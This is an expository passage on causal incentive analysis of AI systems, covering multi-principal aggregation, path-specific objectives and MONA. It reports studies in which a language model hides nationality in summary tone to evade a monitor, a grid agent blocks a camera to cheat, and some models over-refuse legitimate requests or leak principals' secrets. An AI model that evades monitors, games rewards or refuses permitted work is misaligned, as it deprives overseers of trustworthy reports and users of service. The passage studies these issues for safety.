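Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on which alternatives we consider. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a job that pays the same and pleases his parents. Including every alternative doesn't solve the problem, because a donor who cares equally about schools and clinics can then appear to intend to help only schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with the default or with what society considers the moral choice, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

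The signalling game has the same problem. If S's only alternative were always to retreat, S would keep defending even if T were guaranteed not to attack, because defending would still earn it 2.9 and retreating only 2.1. S would then have no intention to influence T and would not count as deceptive. An honest policy seems the right comparison for deception, since we want to know whether S would be honest if honesty didn't lower its payoff.

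Inferring beliefs from behaviour is harder to defend. By this test, T has a "false belief" that S is strong, even though T may know there is a 10% chance that S is weak. And because S always defends, the test implies that S doesn't believe it is weak either, although it has observed its own type. The definition captures that S conceals something and benefits from T's mistake, but this is quite different from the ordinary idea of making someone believe a lie.

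The main argument for behavioural tests is that outsiders can observe what a system does more easily than what it believes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that the behavioural and belief-based definitions of intention agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only for a strict gain. GPT-4 fits this description only roughly. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It may instead have failed to recognise the instructions, or the mention of C-4 may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. A change in behaviour is therefore a reason to investigate, but one test can't settle what the system intended.

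Finally, an agent can have an incentive to do something and still not do it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had an incentive to collect the coin, but it had learned to run there instead. Similarly, the vaccine game shows when a threat would be advantageous, but it isn't evidence that any real assistant has made one.

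Designers can use incentive analysis to find a problem before they build a system, but to predict the system's behaviour they also need evidence about how it chooses. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2008) represent an agent's best strategy separately from its expected behaviour. In their example, each of two baseball managers expects the other to follow expert advice with probability 0.7 and to choose a best response otherwise. A modeller could use the same approach for an assistant that sometimes follows its instructions to be honest even when deception would give it higher utility.

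## Systems that answer to several principals

In the vaccine game, each assistant worked for one human, and the conflict was between teams. When a single system serves several principals, their conflicting interests are all part of its own objective. For example, a household robot takes instructions from everyone in the home, and a shopping assistant may serve both the shopper and the retailer that runs it. The system's incentives to influence each principal depend on how its designer combines their interests.

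### The assistance game

With one principal, the usual model is the assistance game described earlier, in which both players maximise the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The reward depends on parameters θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task, where θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which used an earlier name for these games, stresses that the assistant knows it is trying to maximise the human's reward. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep learning from what the human does, rather than settling on an estimate of the reward and adopting it as its own.

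*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the game as an influence diagram. At each step, the human's action and the assistant's action affect the next state of the world, and the state and θ determine the reward. Information links run from θ to the human's actions and from the human's actions to the assistant's. The assistant never sees the rewards, so it may still be unsure at the end how well it did.

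Since θ has no parents in this diagram, the assistant can't have a control incentive on the human's preferences. The model's assumption that θ has no parents would be false of many recommenders. The assistant can have a control incentive on the human's actions, which affect later states. In reward modelling, a system gets its reward from a model that it learns from human feedback, so it can gain from feedback that misstates what the human wants. An assistant in an assistance game can't gain in this way, because the true θ determines its reward.

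An assistant can have reasons to interfere with a human even when the two share a goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the players may see only part of the world and finds three incentives for a perfectly aligned assistant to obstruct the human's observations.

A MAID requires each utility node to have one owner, but the players in an assistance game share a reward. The simplest solution is to draw two utility nodes with the same parents and the same table. Alternatively, the modeller can make the reward a chance node and give each player a utility node that copies it. The first version is better for studying mistakes in the assistant's objective, because the modeller can change the assistant's table without changing the human's.

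The shared node makes it harder to identify the agents by experiment. When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to an assistance game with two human decisions and two robot decisions, it assigns all four to a single agent. They suggest that a condition based on sufficient recall might separate the two players. This seems promising because the human's best way to signal θ depends on how the robot interprets the signal, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human signals. A single agent that made both decisions would therefore lack sufficient recall, while two separate agents could each have it.

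An assistance game can also have several equilibria. Suppose a human can ring a bell once or twice, and an assistant can bring tea or coffee. One ring can mean either drink, as long as both players use the same code. The 2016 paper's method for computing the best pair of policies assumes that someone can program both players to follow one plan, which the paper calls infeasible in reality.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that the human and the assistant can run separately over T rounds. Their total reward is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint policy's, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and the assistant share a string of random numbers, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, which is close to the best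 possible.

### Drawing two principals

Suppose Alice and Bob share a household assistant. Each has preferences (θ_A and θ_B) and decides what instructions to give (I_A and I_B). The assistant sees both instructions and chooses an action, D. Two chance nodes, W_A and W_B, represent how well the result suits each principal.

Alice's utility U_A equals W_A, Bob's utility U_B equals W_B, and the assistant's utility U_S is some function f(W_A, W_B). U_S takes W_A and W_B as inputs, rather than U_A and U_B, because by convention no arrow leaves a utility node. Alice's half of the diagram has the arrows θ_A → I_A → D → W_A → U_A, along with θ_A → W_A and W_A → U_S. Bob's half has the same structure. If the principals rate the result instead of giving instructions, each rating is a decision that comes after D, and U_S depends on the ratings.

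If the assistant can change what Alice wants, the modeller has to split θ_A into her original and later preferences, with an arrow from one of the assistant's earlier actions to her later preferences. The same goes for Bob. The graph then admits a control incentive on both principals' later preferences for any f that uses both W_A and W_B. We need to know f to find out whose preferences the assistant gains more by changing.

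*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the question of whose interests count as a separate source of misalignment. A system can have a well-specified objective and be easy to monitor, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix also counts people whom a system merely affects as principals, whereas in the diagram above Bob's sister, who visits at weekends, is only a stakeholder.

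### A weighted sum

The most common choice for the assistant's utility is a weighted sum, w_A W_A + w_B W_B. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in 1955. It has four premises:

1. Each principal ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. The system also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every principal is indifferent between two gambles, so is the system.
4. Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

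It follows that the system's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, plus a constant. If we strengthen the third premise so that the system prefers whatever one principal prefers and no other opposes, all the weights are positive.

People often violate the first premise, but it is a common idealisation. The second is more controversial. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert. With equal weights and equal utilities, the system is indifferent between giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees has to reject the second premise, because an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a gamble to each of its possible results.

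The third premise seems reasonable for a system that exists only to serve Alice and Bob. But it means that harm to Bob's sister doesn't count unless Alice or Bob cares about it. It also takes the principals' preferences as given, even if the system helped to produce them.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a closely related result geometrically. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy makes one principal better off without making another worse off. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. If the system can randomise between policies, the points form a convex shape. A Pareto optimal policy lies on its upper right edge, where some straight line touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities.

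The argument doesn't determine the weights or provide a common unit for comparing the principals' utilities. Alice's utilities multiplied by ten would describe the same preferences, but the system would then give her ten times as much weight. Someone has to decide how to compare Alice's gains with Bob's, and the principals may disagree about that too.

### Bargaining

John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem avoids the choice of units. Let d_A and d_B be what Alice and Bob would get if they failed to agree. The system chooses the policy that maximises the product of their expected gains:

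$$(\mathbb{E}[W_A]-d_A)\,(\mathbb{E}[W_B]-d_B).$$

Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten multiplies the product of the principals' gains by ten for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. At the solution, the product rule acts like a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is inversely proportional to their gain.

A utility node can't represent this rule directly, because agents in a MAID maximise the expected value of their utility nodes. In the ticket example, suppose the ticket is worth 1 and failing to agree is worth 0. A coin toss gives each principal an expected gain of 1/2, for a product of 1/4. But after the toss, one of them has nothing, so a node that multiplied their actual gains would always be zero.

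The modeller can instead work out the bargain first and give the system the resulting weights. In the ticket example these weights are equal, so the bargain would also have to specify the toss.

If the principals settle the bargain before the system acts, the system has the same incentives as with any other weighted sum. If the system recalculates the bargain as it acts, it gains most by pleasing whoever has gained least so far. It also has a reason to make the principals' alternatives worse, since lowering d_B increases Bob's gain as much as raising W_B does. A household assistant could do this by letting the old appliances break down.

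### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can fail when the principals have different beliefs, contrary to Harsanyi's fourth premise. In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

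If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy before they see the cake. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the colour can't give both of them 27, because it does the same thing whatever the colour. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives her all of it if her weight is above 2/3, and gives Bob all of it if her weight is below 1/3.

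The general result is that the robot must evaluate Alice's utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his, and multiply each principal's weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to what the robot has observed. After observations o and actions a, it chooses the next action to maximise

$$w_A\,P^A(o\mid do(a))\;\mathbb{E}^A[U_A\mid o,a]\;+\;w_B\,P^B(o\mid do(a))\;\mathbb{E}^B[U_B\mid o,a].$$

The robot's own past actions appear inside do(·), so the robot does not treat them as evidence for either principal. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the ratio of the weights does not change.

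In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) test this on a simulated frozen lake. One principal believes that every move succeeds and wants the agent to reach goal 1. The other believes that a fifth of moves slip and wants it to reach goal 2. On a lake where no moves slipped, the agent started towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. On a slippery lake, the first move slipped, so the first principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

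The losing principal's estimate of their future reward falls sharply when the agent turns away. Desai and colleagues note that this could tempt that principal to end the cooperation, even though both principals liked the policy at the start.

The robot itself has no reason to manipulate the evidence. Its problem is equivalent to one in which a weighted coin flip has already determined whether Alice's or Bob's model of the world is true. None of its actions can change how the coin landed, so it gains only by learning the result.

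Among the principals, by contrast, Alice would gain by secretly dyeing the cake red, and Bob could gain by misstating his beliefs. Suppose the initial weights are equal and Bob is only 60% sure the cake is green. If he admits this, he gets all of a green cake and none of a red one, for an expected value of 18. If he claims to think both colors equally likely, he still gets all of a green cake but also half of a red one, which raises his expected value to 26 by his real beliefs. Critch and Russell rule out this misreporting by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs. They leave to future work the case where principals keep acting after the system starts.

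### Ranked principals

Developers of language models rank principals instead of weighting them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* places OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on the model) and then to users. But this order isn't strict. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests.

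If Alice strictly outranked Bob, the system would maximise W_A and consider W_B only to break ties. A single utility node with value K·W_A + W_B could produce the same choices for some very large K, but no K is large enough in every case if other agents can randomise, because two policies can then differ by an arbitrarily small amount in Alice's expected welfare. A strict ranking also seems a poor rule for welfare, because it would sacrifice everything Bob cares about for a trivial gain to Alice.

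The published rules mostly avoid this problem because they rank instructions rather than welfare. The system can give a user's request full weight wherever the developer has said nothing against it. In a diagram, Alice's instruction would limit the actions available to the system, and Bob's would determine which of the remaining actions it takes.

The table compares the incentives under these rules. Suppose the assistant's plan is worth 6 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and each would get 2 without the assistant. The assistant can persuade one of them to like the plan more, which raises the plan's value to that person by 1.

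| Rule | Before | After persuading Alice | After persuading Bob | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 11 | 11 | Neither |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, after evidence that favours Alice's beliefs | 5.8 | 6.7 | 5.9 | Alice |
| Product of gains, recalculated | 8 | 10 | 12 | Bob |
| Strict ranking with Alice first | (6, 4) | (7, 4) | (6, 5) | Alice |

With a weighted sum, the system gains most by targeting the principal with the highest product of weight and persuadability, so a gullible principal with a small weight can be a better target than a stubborn one with a large weight. With a strict ranking that puts Alice above Bob, Bob's opinions matter only when Alice is indifferent. When the ranking applies to instructions, the system gains most by persuading Alice to lift a restriction. These comparisons assume that the objective uses the principals' final preferences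 rather than their initial ones.

### The principals' own incentives

A principal who shares a system with others has a reason to steer it toward their own goals. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several principals who independently offer incentives to the same agent. In a MAID of this model, each principal chooses a schedule of payments, and the agent sees all the schedules before it acts.

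Suppose Alice would gain 5 from one plan, Bob would gain 3 from another, and the agent cares only about money. In one equilibrium, both offer the agent 3 and it breaks the tie in Alice's favour, so the more valuable plan wins. Bob would have to pay more than his plan is worth to win, and Alice would lose her plan if she offered less.

The outcome is often worse when the principals can't observe the agent's action. Bernheim and Whinston show that rival principals then get an efficient action only if, by cooperating, they could have obtained it without paying more than they would if the action were observable.

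A person who rates an AI system's answers usually loses nothing by giving a more extreme rating. If the system maximises the sum of Alice's and Bob's ratings, both have a reason to use the ends of the scale, and the sum no longer reflects who cares more.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) analyse a similar problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Several people demonstrate to a robot how they would act, and the robot infers what they want and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. But each person wants the robot to maximise their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

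Suppose a robot divides its time between the house and the garden by averaging two demonstrations. Alice wants it to spend 20% of its time in the garden, and Bob wants 60%. If both demonstrate what they want, it spends 40% there. But if Alice demonstrates 20%, Bob can get his 60% by demonstrating 100%. Alice's best response is then to demonstrate 0%, so neither demonstration shows what the person wants, and the robot spends half its time in the garden.

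Fickinger and colleagues prove that a person can compute the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time for a common family of learning methods that match averages in this way, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. An earlier paper with the same title (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) tested misleading demonstrations in a small grid world. Honesty was the simulated demonstrator's best strategy against one other person, but misleading the robot worked better against another with different preferences.

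Changing the learning method can't fully solve the problem. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if everyone always has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, the method must be a random mixture of two unattractive kinds of method, one that allows only two possible outcomes and one that lets a single person choose from a menu.

The theorem assumes that people care only about what the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose learning from work whose results matter to the person doing it. Let β be the importance of those results relative to the robot's later action. For a single choice that each person values at a whole number between 0 and M, a misleading demonstration costs at least β and gains at most M. If β is greater than M, honesty is always best. (The paper states the same bound for demonstrations with several steps, where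 it appears to need multiplying by the number of steps, because the robot's later rewards add up.)

Smaller stakes can also reduce the incentive to lie. In a plurality vote with three voters and three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie when voting has no direct consequences, but only a ninth do when β is 1.

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, shows what can happen without such costs. It learned from conversations on Twitter, and pranksters took less than a day to train it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues point out that Tay's users wanted entertainment while its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, and that extreme messages gave the pranksters disproportionate influence.

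### One agent for each principal

Giving each principal their own agent avoids having to combine utilities inside one system, but the agents then have to deal with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control failures, in which an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, from cooperation failures, in which agents that do act as their principals want still produce a bad result together.

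In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both take the coastal road, each loses 2. Suppose the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one had taken the coastal road, the average would have been 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games this kind of shortfall can be almost as large as the range of payoffs allows, even with perfect control.

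They divide control and cooperation further into alignment and capability, and measure each on a scale from 0 to 1. IA_i is how closely agent i's preferences match its principal's, and CC is how well the agents overcome their differences. Suppose the strength of each principal's preferences is r times that of their agent's. The principals' average welfare then falls short of the best possible by at most

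$$\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)\;+\;r\big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big].$$

Here n is the number of principals, m̂_i is the strength of principal i's preferences and K is a constant that depends on the measure of difference between preferences. The agents' average utility is w_★ in the best case, w_0 in the worst Nash equilibrium and w_ε in the worst outcome consistent with the agents' individual mistakes. The first term is the possible loss from misaligned agents, the second from their mistakes and the third from failure to cooperate.

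If the ratio r differs between principals, even perfectly aligned and capable agents may not maximise the principals' total welfare. They reach a Pareto optimal outcome, but it may favour a principal whose agent has preferences on a larger scale. The problem of choosing weights therefore remains, because the agents' utility scales implicitly weight the principals' welfare.

Sourbut and colleagues checked the bound on randomly generated games. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data, because one may never see what a more capable agent would have done. Their model assumes that each principal has exactly one agent and that the principals do not act.

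### Experiments with language-model agents

The theory so far assumes that a system maximises the utility in its diagram. Several experiments published in 2026 show how language-model agents behave when different parties' interests conflict.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which an agent represents one party against another. In one scenario, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and knows that the seller would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price and then demands an immediate answer to a lower offer. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in, or hints that the seller is eager. In other scenarios, the seller asks for a summary of their own notes, and the agent fails if it refuses.

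The main comparison used 36 of 75 scenarios, each with three system prompts, and repeated the tests five times. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of conversations, three failed in at least 53.6%, and one fell in between. The three worst models refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations and leaked information in only 3%. The nine best refused legitimate requests in 14% and leaked information in 12%. GPT-5, one of the three worst, failed 93% of the time on new scenarios.

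Refusing to summarise the principal's own notes doesn't help the principal, so the three worst models were not maximising their principals' utility. Li and Shi also tried prompts with explicit loyalty rules, and trained smaller models to imitate a model that had those rules. Both methods reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 10,298 examples to test whether agents reveal information that the other side can exploit, and whether false or irrelevant claims change their decisions. GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. It also changed its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency.

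Huang and colleagues then trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to infer the principal's secrets. For negotiations, the reward was U − 0.5L, where U is progress on the task and L is the share of sensitive information revealed, weighted by its importance. The trained 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less per response, and their task performance rose by up to 11 points.

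This result shows that a stated objective can change an agent's behaviour, but the objective still permits disloyalty. Revealing everything carries a penalty of only 0.5, so it would be worthwhile if it raised U from 0.33 to 1. A perfect optimiser of this reward might therefore leak more than a less capable one.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the most direct test of optimisation. An agent can either earn 0.35 for its own task or lose k in reward to discover a hidden danger that threatens a teammate. If it helps, the team succeeds and the agent gets a share α of a reward of 1, so helping is in its own interest only if α is greater than 0.35 + k. The teammate's behaviour was scripted, and each model made 3,015 decisions.

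OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. The share at which it switched differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of such cases. In their explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put protecting the teammate first.

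No fixed value placed on the teammate's safety in Fable 5's utility node seems to explain the results of both the first experiment and a second one, in which copies of the model played both roles. In the second experiment, the model helped only 55.6% of the time when k was zero and 5.6% when k was 0.15. For any k below 0.3, both copies would have scored higher if both had helped.

A diagram with the stated payoffs would therefore have predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's choices well in the scripted test and Fable 5's badly. All three studies mainly examine how an agent treats an opponent or teammate, so they provide little evidence about whether a system that serves both Alice and Bob would try to change what either of them wants.

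## Objectives that ignore selected causal paths

If an assistant's objective depends on what Alice and Bob want after it has acted, it can gain by changing what they want. A designer could try to prevent this by rewarding the assistant for leaving them with the right preferences, but would then have to decide which preferences are right. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) avoid that decision with an objective that gives a system no credit for utility it gains by changing people's preferences, whatever it changes them to.

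### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world a delicate state if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. There may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs to reward, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one. In other cases, the reward is easy to state but useless or illegal. A system that has tampered with its own reward mechanism may no longer face the penalty for tampering, and a trading system that aims for a particular market price may be breaking the law.

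Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state protects it only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions.

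### Building the objective

A channel is a causal path from the system's decision through some stakeholder's state or decision to the system's utility. Cutting a channel means computing the objective as if the system's action had no effect along that path. For a delicate state Z, the designer does this in three steps:

1. Choose a default action ā.
2. Work out Z_ā, the delicate state that the default action would have produced.
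3. Score each possible action a by the utility it would earn if it had all its usual effects, except that the delicate state stayed at Z_ā.

The system then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big].$$

This is a path-specific objective, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure the effect of a change from ā to a through chosen arrows only. Here that effect is the score above minus the utility of the default action. That utility is the same whichever action is being scored, so subtracting it doesn't affect the choice. If the system acts repeatedly, the designer assumes a policy for its later actions and scores one action at a time.

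In model A of the recommender, suppose the default is neutral posts. These leave the user calm, so polarising posts now score 8 instead of 14. Neutral posts still score 10, so the system shows them.

The control incentive disappears because the new objective uses Z_ā regardless of what the system does, so the two sides of the inequality that defines the incentive are always equal. In the diagram that describes the objective, no directed path runs from the decision to Z.

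The diagram that describes the world still has that path, so side effects remain. In model B, where clicks don't depend on the user's mood, cutting the path from the objective doesn't change any scores, and the system still agitates the user.

In other cases, cutting the path prevents the harm. In a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Koen Holtman imagines a system that suggests five posts, one at a time, to a user who may leave at any point. The user follows a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time. Anyone who reads one panda post becomes a panda enthusiast and follows every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, against 0.97 for five cat posts. If the objective ignores any change in the user's opinion of pandas, the panda sequence scores only 0.66, so the system suggests cats.

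### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes a long path, it arrives late and earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path.

An ordinary agent barges. A designer who anticipated this could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the agent's total for barging to −1 and make the long path better. The path-specific objective also leads the agent to take the long path, but without the penalty. It holds the person's position fixed at "on the path", so the agent gains nothing by planning to clear the way. The table also gives each agent's reward with the penalty included, to measure what the designer wanted.

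| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident. Because it updates the fixed position at every step, it then takes the short path, which is now open. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent responds to changes in the world without trying to cause them. That seems right if the person has gone for a swim, but it is less comfortable if the agent has just pushed them in, since the objective gives it no reason to help them out of the water.

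### Choosing a baseline

In model A, the system showed neutral posts only because neutral posts were the default. If polarising posts were the default, the user would be agitated in every comparison. Polarising posts would then score 14 and neutral ones 6, so the system would show polarising posts. It has no control incentive on the user's mood in either case.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the baseline:

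- A policy baseline simulates how the delicate state would develop if the system followed a policy the designer trusts. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole situation.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, such as people's tastes getting slightly stronger over time.
- A fixed-state baseline holds the state at its current value. This is the easiest to compute and works best when the designer expects little change.

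The baseline must not depend on the action that the system is choosing, even indirectly, because the control incentive would then return.

The recommender design that rewards predicted clicks effectively has a fixed-state baseline if the predictions use the user's original opinions. Carey and colleagues suggested that one way to keep the effects of changed opinions out of the predictions is to train the prediction model on users who had each seen only one post. Holtman objects that this would leave so little usable data that the recommendations might become much worse.

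### Effects over several steps

A designer can identify the path-specific effect from experiments for a single time step, but generally not over several steps, however much data they collect. This happens when an action changes something that affects utility both through the delicate state and by another route.

Suppose tonight's posts affect whether a user comes back tomorrow, and coming back affects both clicks and the user's interests. To score tonight's posts, the designer needs to know whether the user would come back after seeing them, which determines the clicks. The designer also needs to know whether the same user would have come back after the default posts, which determines the interests to hold fixed, but nobody can observe both outcomes.

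For example, suppose half of all users come back after either set of posts. Those who come back become keen on the service. A user who is present and keen makes 10 clicks, and any other user makes none. If the same people come back after either set, the posts score 5 on average. If each set brings back exactly the people the other would not, the posts score 0. Every experiment would give the same results in both situations.

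In a simulator, the designer can run both cases with the same random inputs and compute the score exactly, although the result is only as accurate as the simulator. Without one, the designer has to approximate the score. For example, drawing the user's interests from a separate run of the default policy would give a score of 2.5 in both worlds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their three baselines remove the control incentive even when they estimate the effect inaccurately.

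### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation other researchers had built to study recommenders that change their users. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each recommender is a neural network that chooses articles and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst.

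The experiment treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy and the change in loyalty were about the same as with ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations as its default, did slightly better than the other two.

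Preferences still drifted under all three, and even when the recommendations were random. The simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, so their preferences are not stable. An accurate recommender also speeds up the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, even though it has no incentive to cause drift. The experiment can't show how much drift would be acceptable, because the designers had no measure of good preferences to compare the results with.

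The simulation supports the limited claim that removing the incentive reduces one source of influence. It also suggests that stability is the method's most demanding assumption. A single example of harmless-looking behaviour that does damage shows that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. They give a plausible case in which stability would fail for real users, where the articles that best fit someone's current views would also radicalise them.

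### Influence through a correlated variable

A cut can also fail because the system's model attributes the effect of the delicate state to something else. *Counterfactual control incentives* gives the example of a mobile game that matches new players with opponents and earns money when the new players buy weapons. A sword and an expensive, flashy mace are equally good, but a new player who loses to an opponent with the mace overrates it and buys one.

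The designer cuts the channel through the player's ranking of the weapons, so the system has to predict what the player would buy with their original ranking. But losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one. In the system's data, players who have learned about maces always overrate them too, so the data can't show whether the knowledge or the overrating leads to the purchase. If the system's model attributes the purchase to knowledge, the cut has no effect and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces.

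Holtman replies that the designer can also cut the channel through knowledge. But each further cut weakens the system's ability to increase sales, and he notes that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result. The example seems most worrying for psychological states, which are hard to measure separately. Someone's trust in a source, their knowledge of a topic and their opinion about it may all change after the same conversation.

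### MONA

A designer who can't list the delicate states can shorten the system's planning horizon instead. *MONA* trains each action only on the reward for that step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The objective therefore ignores every causal path through later states or rewards, including harmless ones, as the paper's control-incentive theorem implies. The path through the overseer's present judgement remains, so the system can still gain from an action that merely looks good.

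One experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to process synthetic loan applications. The model first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers set the correct answers to match nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

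The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, only the first model's score fell sharply. Each result held in all five training runs.

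The protection failed when the approval depended on outcomes. In one version, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision determined the summary's approval. The model learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality. The frozen copy acts like a second party with a fixed decision rule, and the new approval reopened a causal path from the summary, through the copy's decision, to the approval.

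*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a newer test in a small grid world from the original work. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the data released with the original work, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. Heath then replaced the ideal approval signal with classifiers trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because the training runs were short and mostly used a single random seed, and an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat.

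MONA's developers also tried it with two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. But agents trained either way settled into bidding up to their limits, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Cutting the channel through another party's decision

Sahbane and colleagues applied a path-specific objective to their signalling game, in which S defends or retreats and T decides whether to attack. They removed the arrow from S's decision to T's while training S, and assumed that T followed its Nash equilibrium policy. S could then earn only the 1 point given for defending when strong or retreating when weak, so it learned the honest policy.

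In this game, the default action doesn't matter. S's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on T's, so whichever value T's action is fixed at, it adds the same amount to each of S's options. The default mattered in model A because the value of polarising posts depended on the user's mood.

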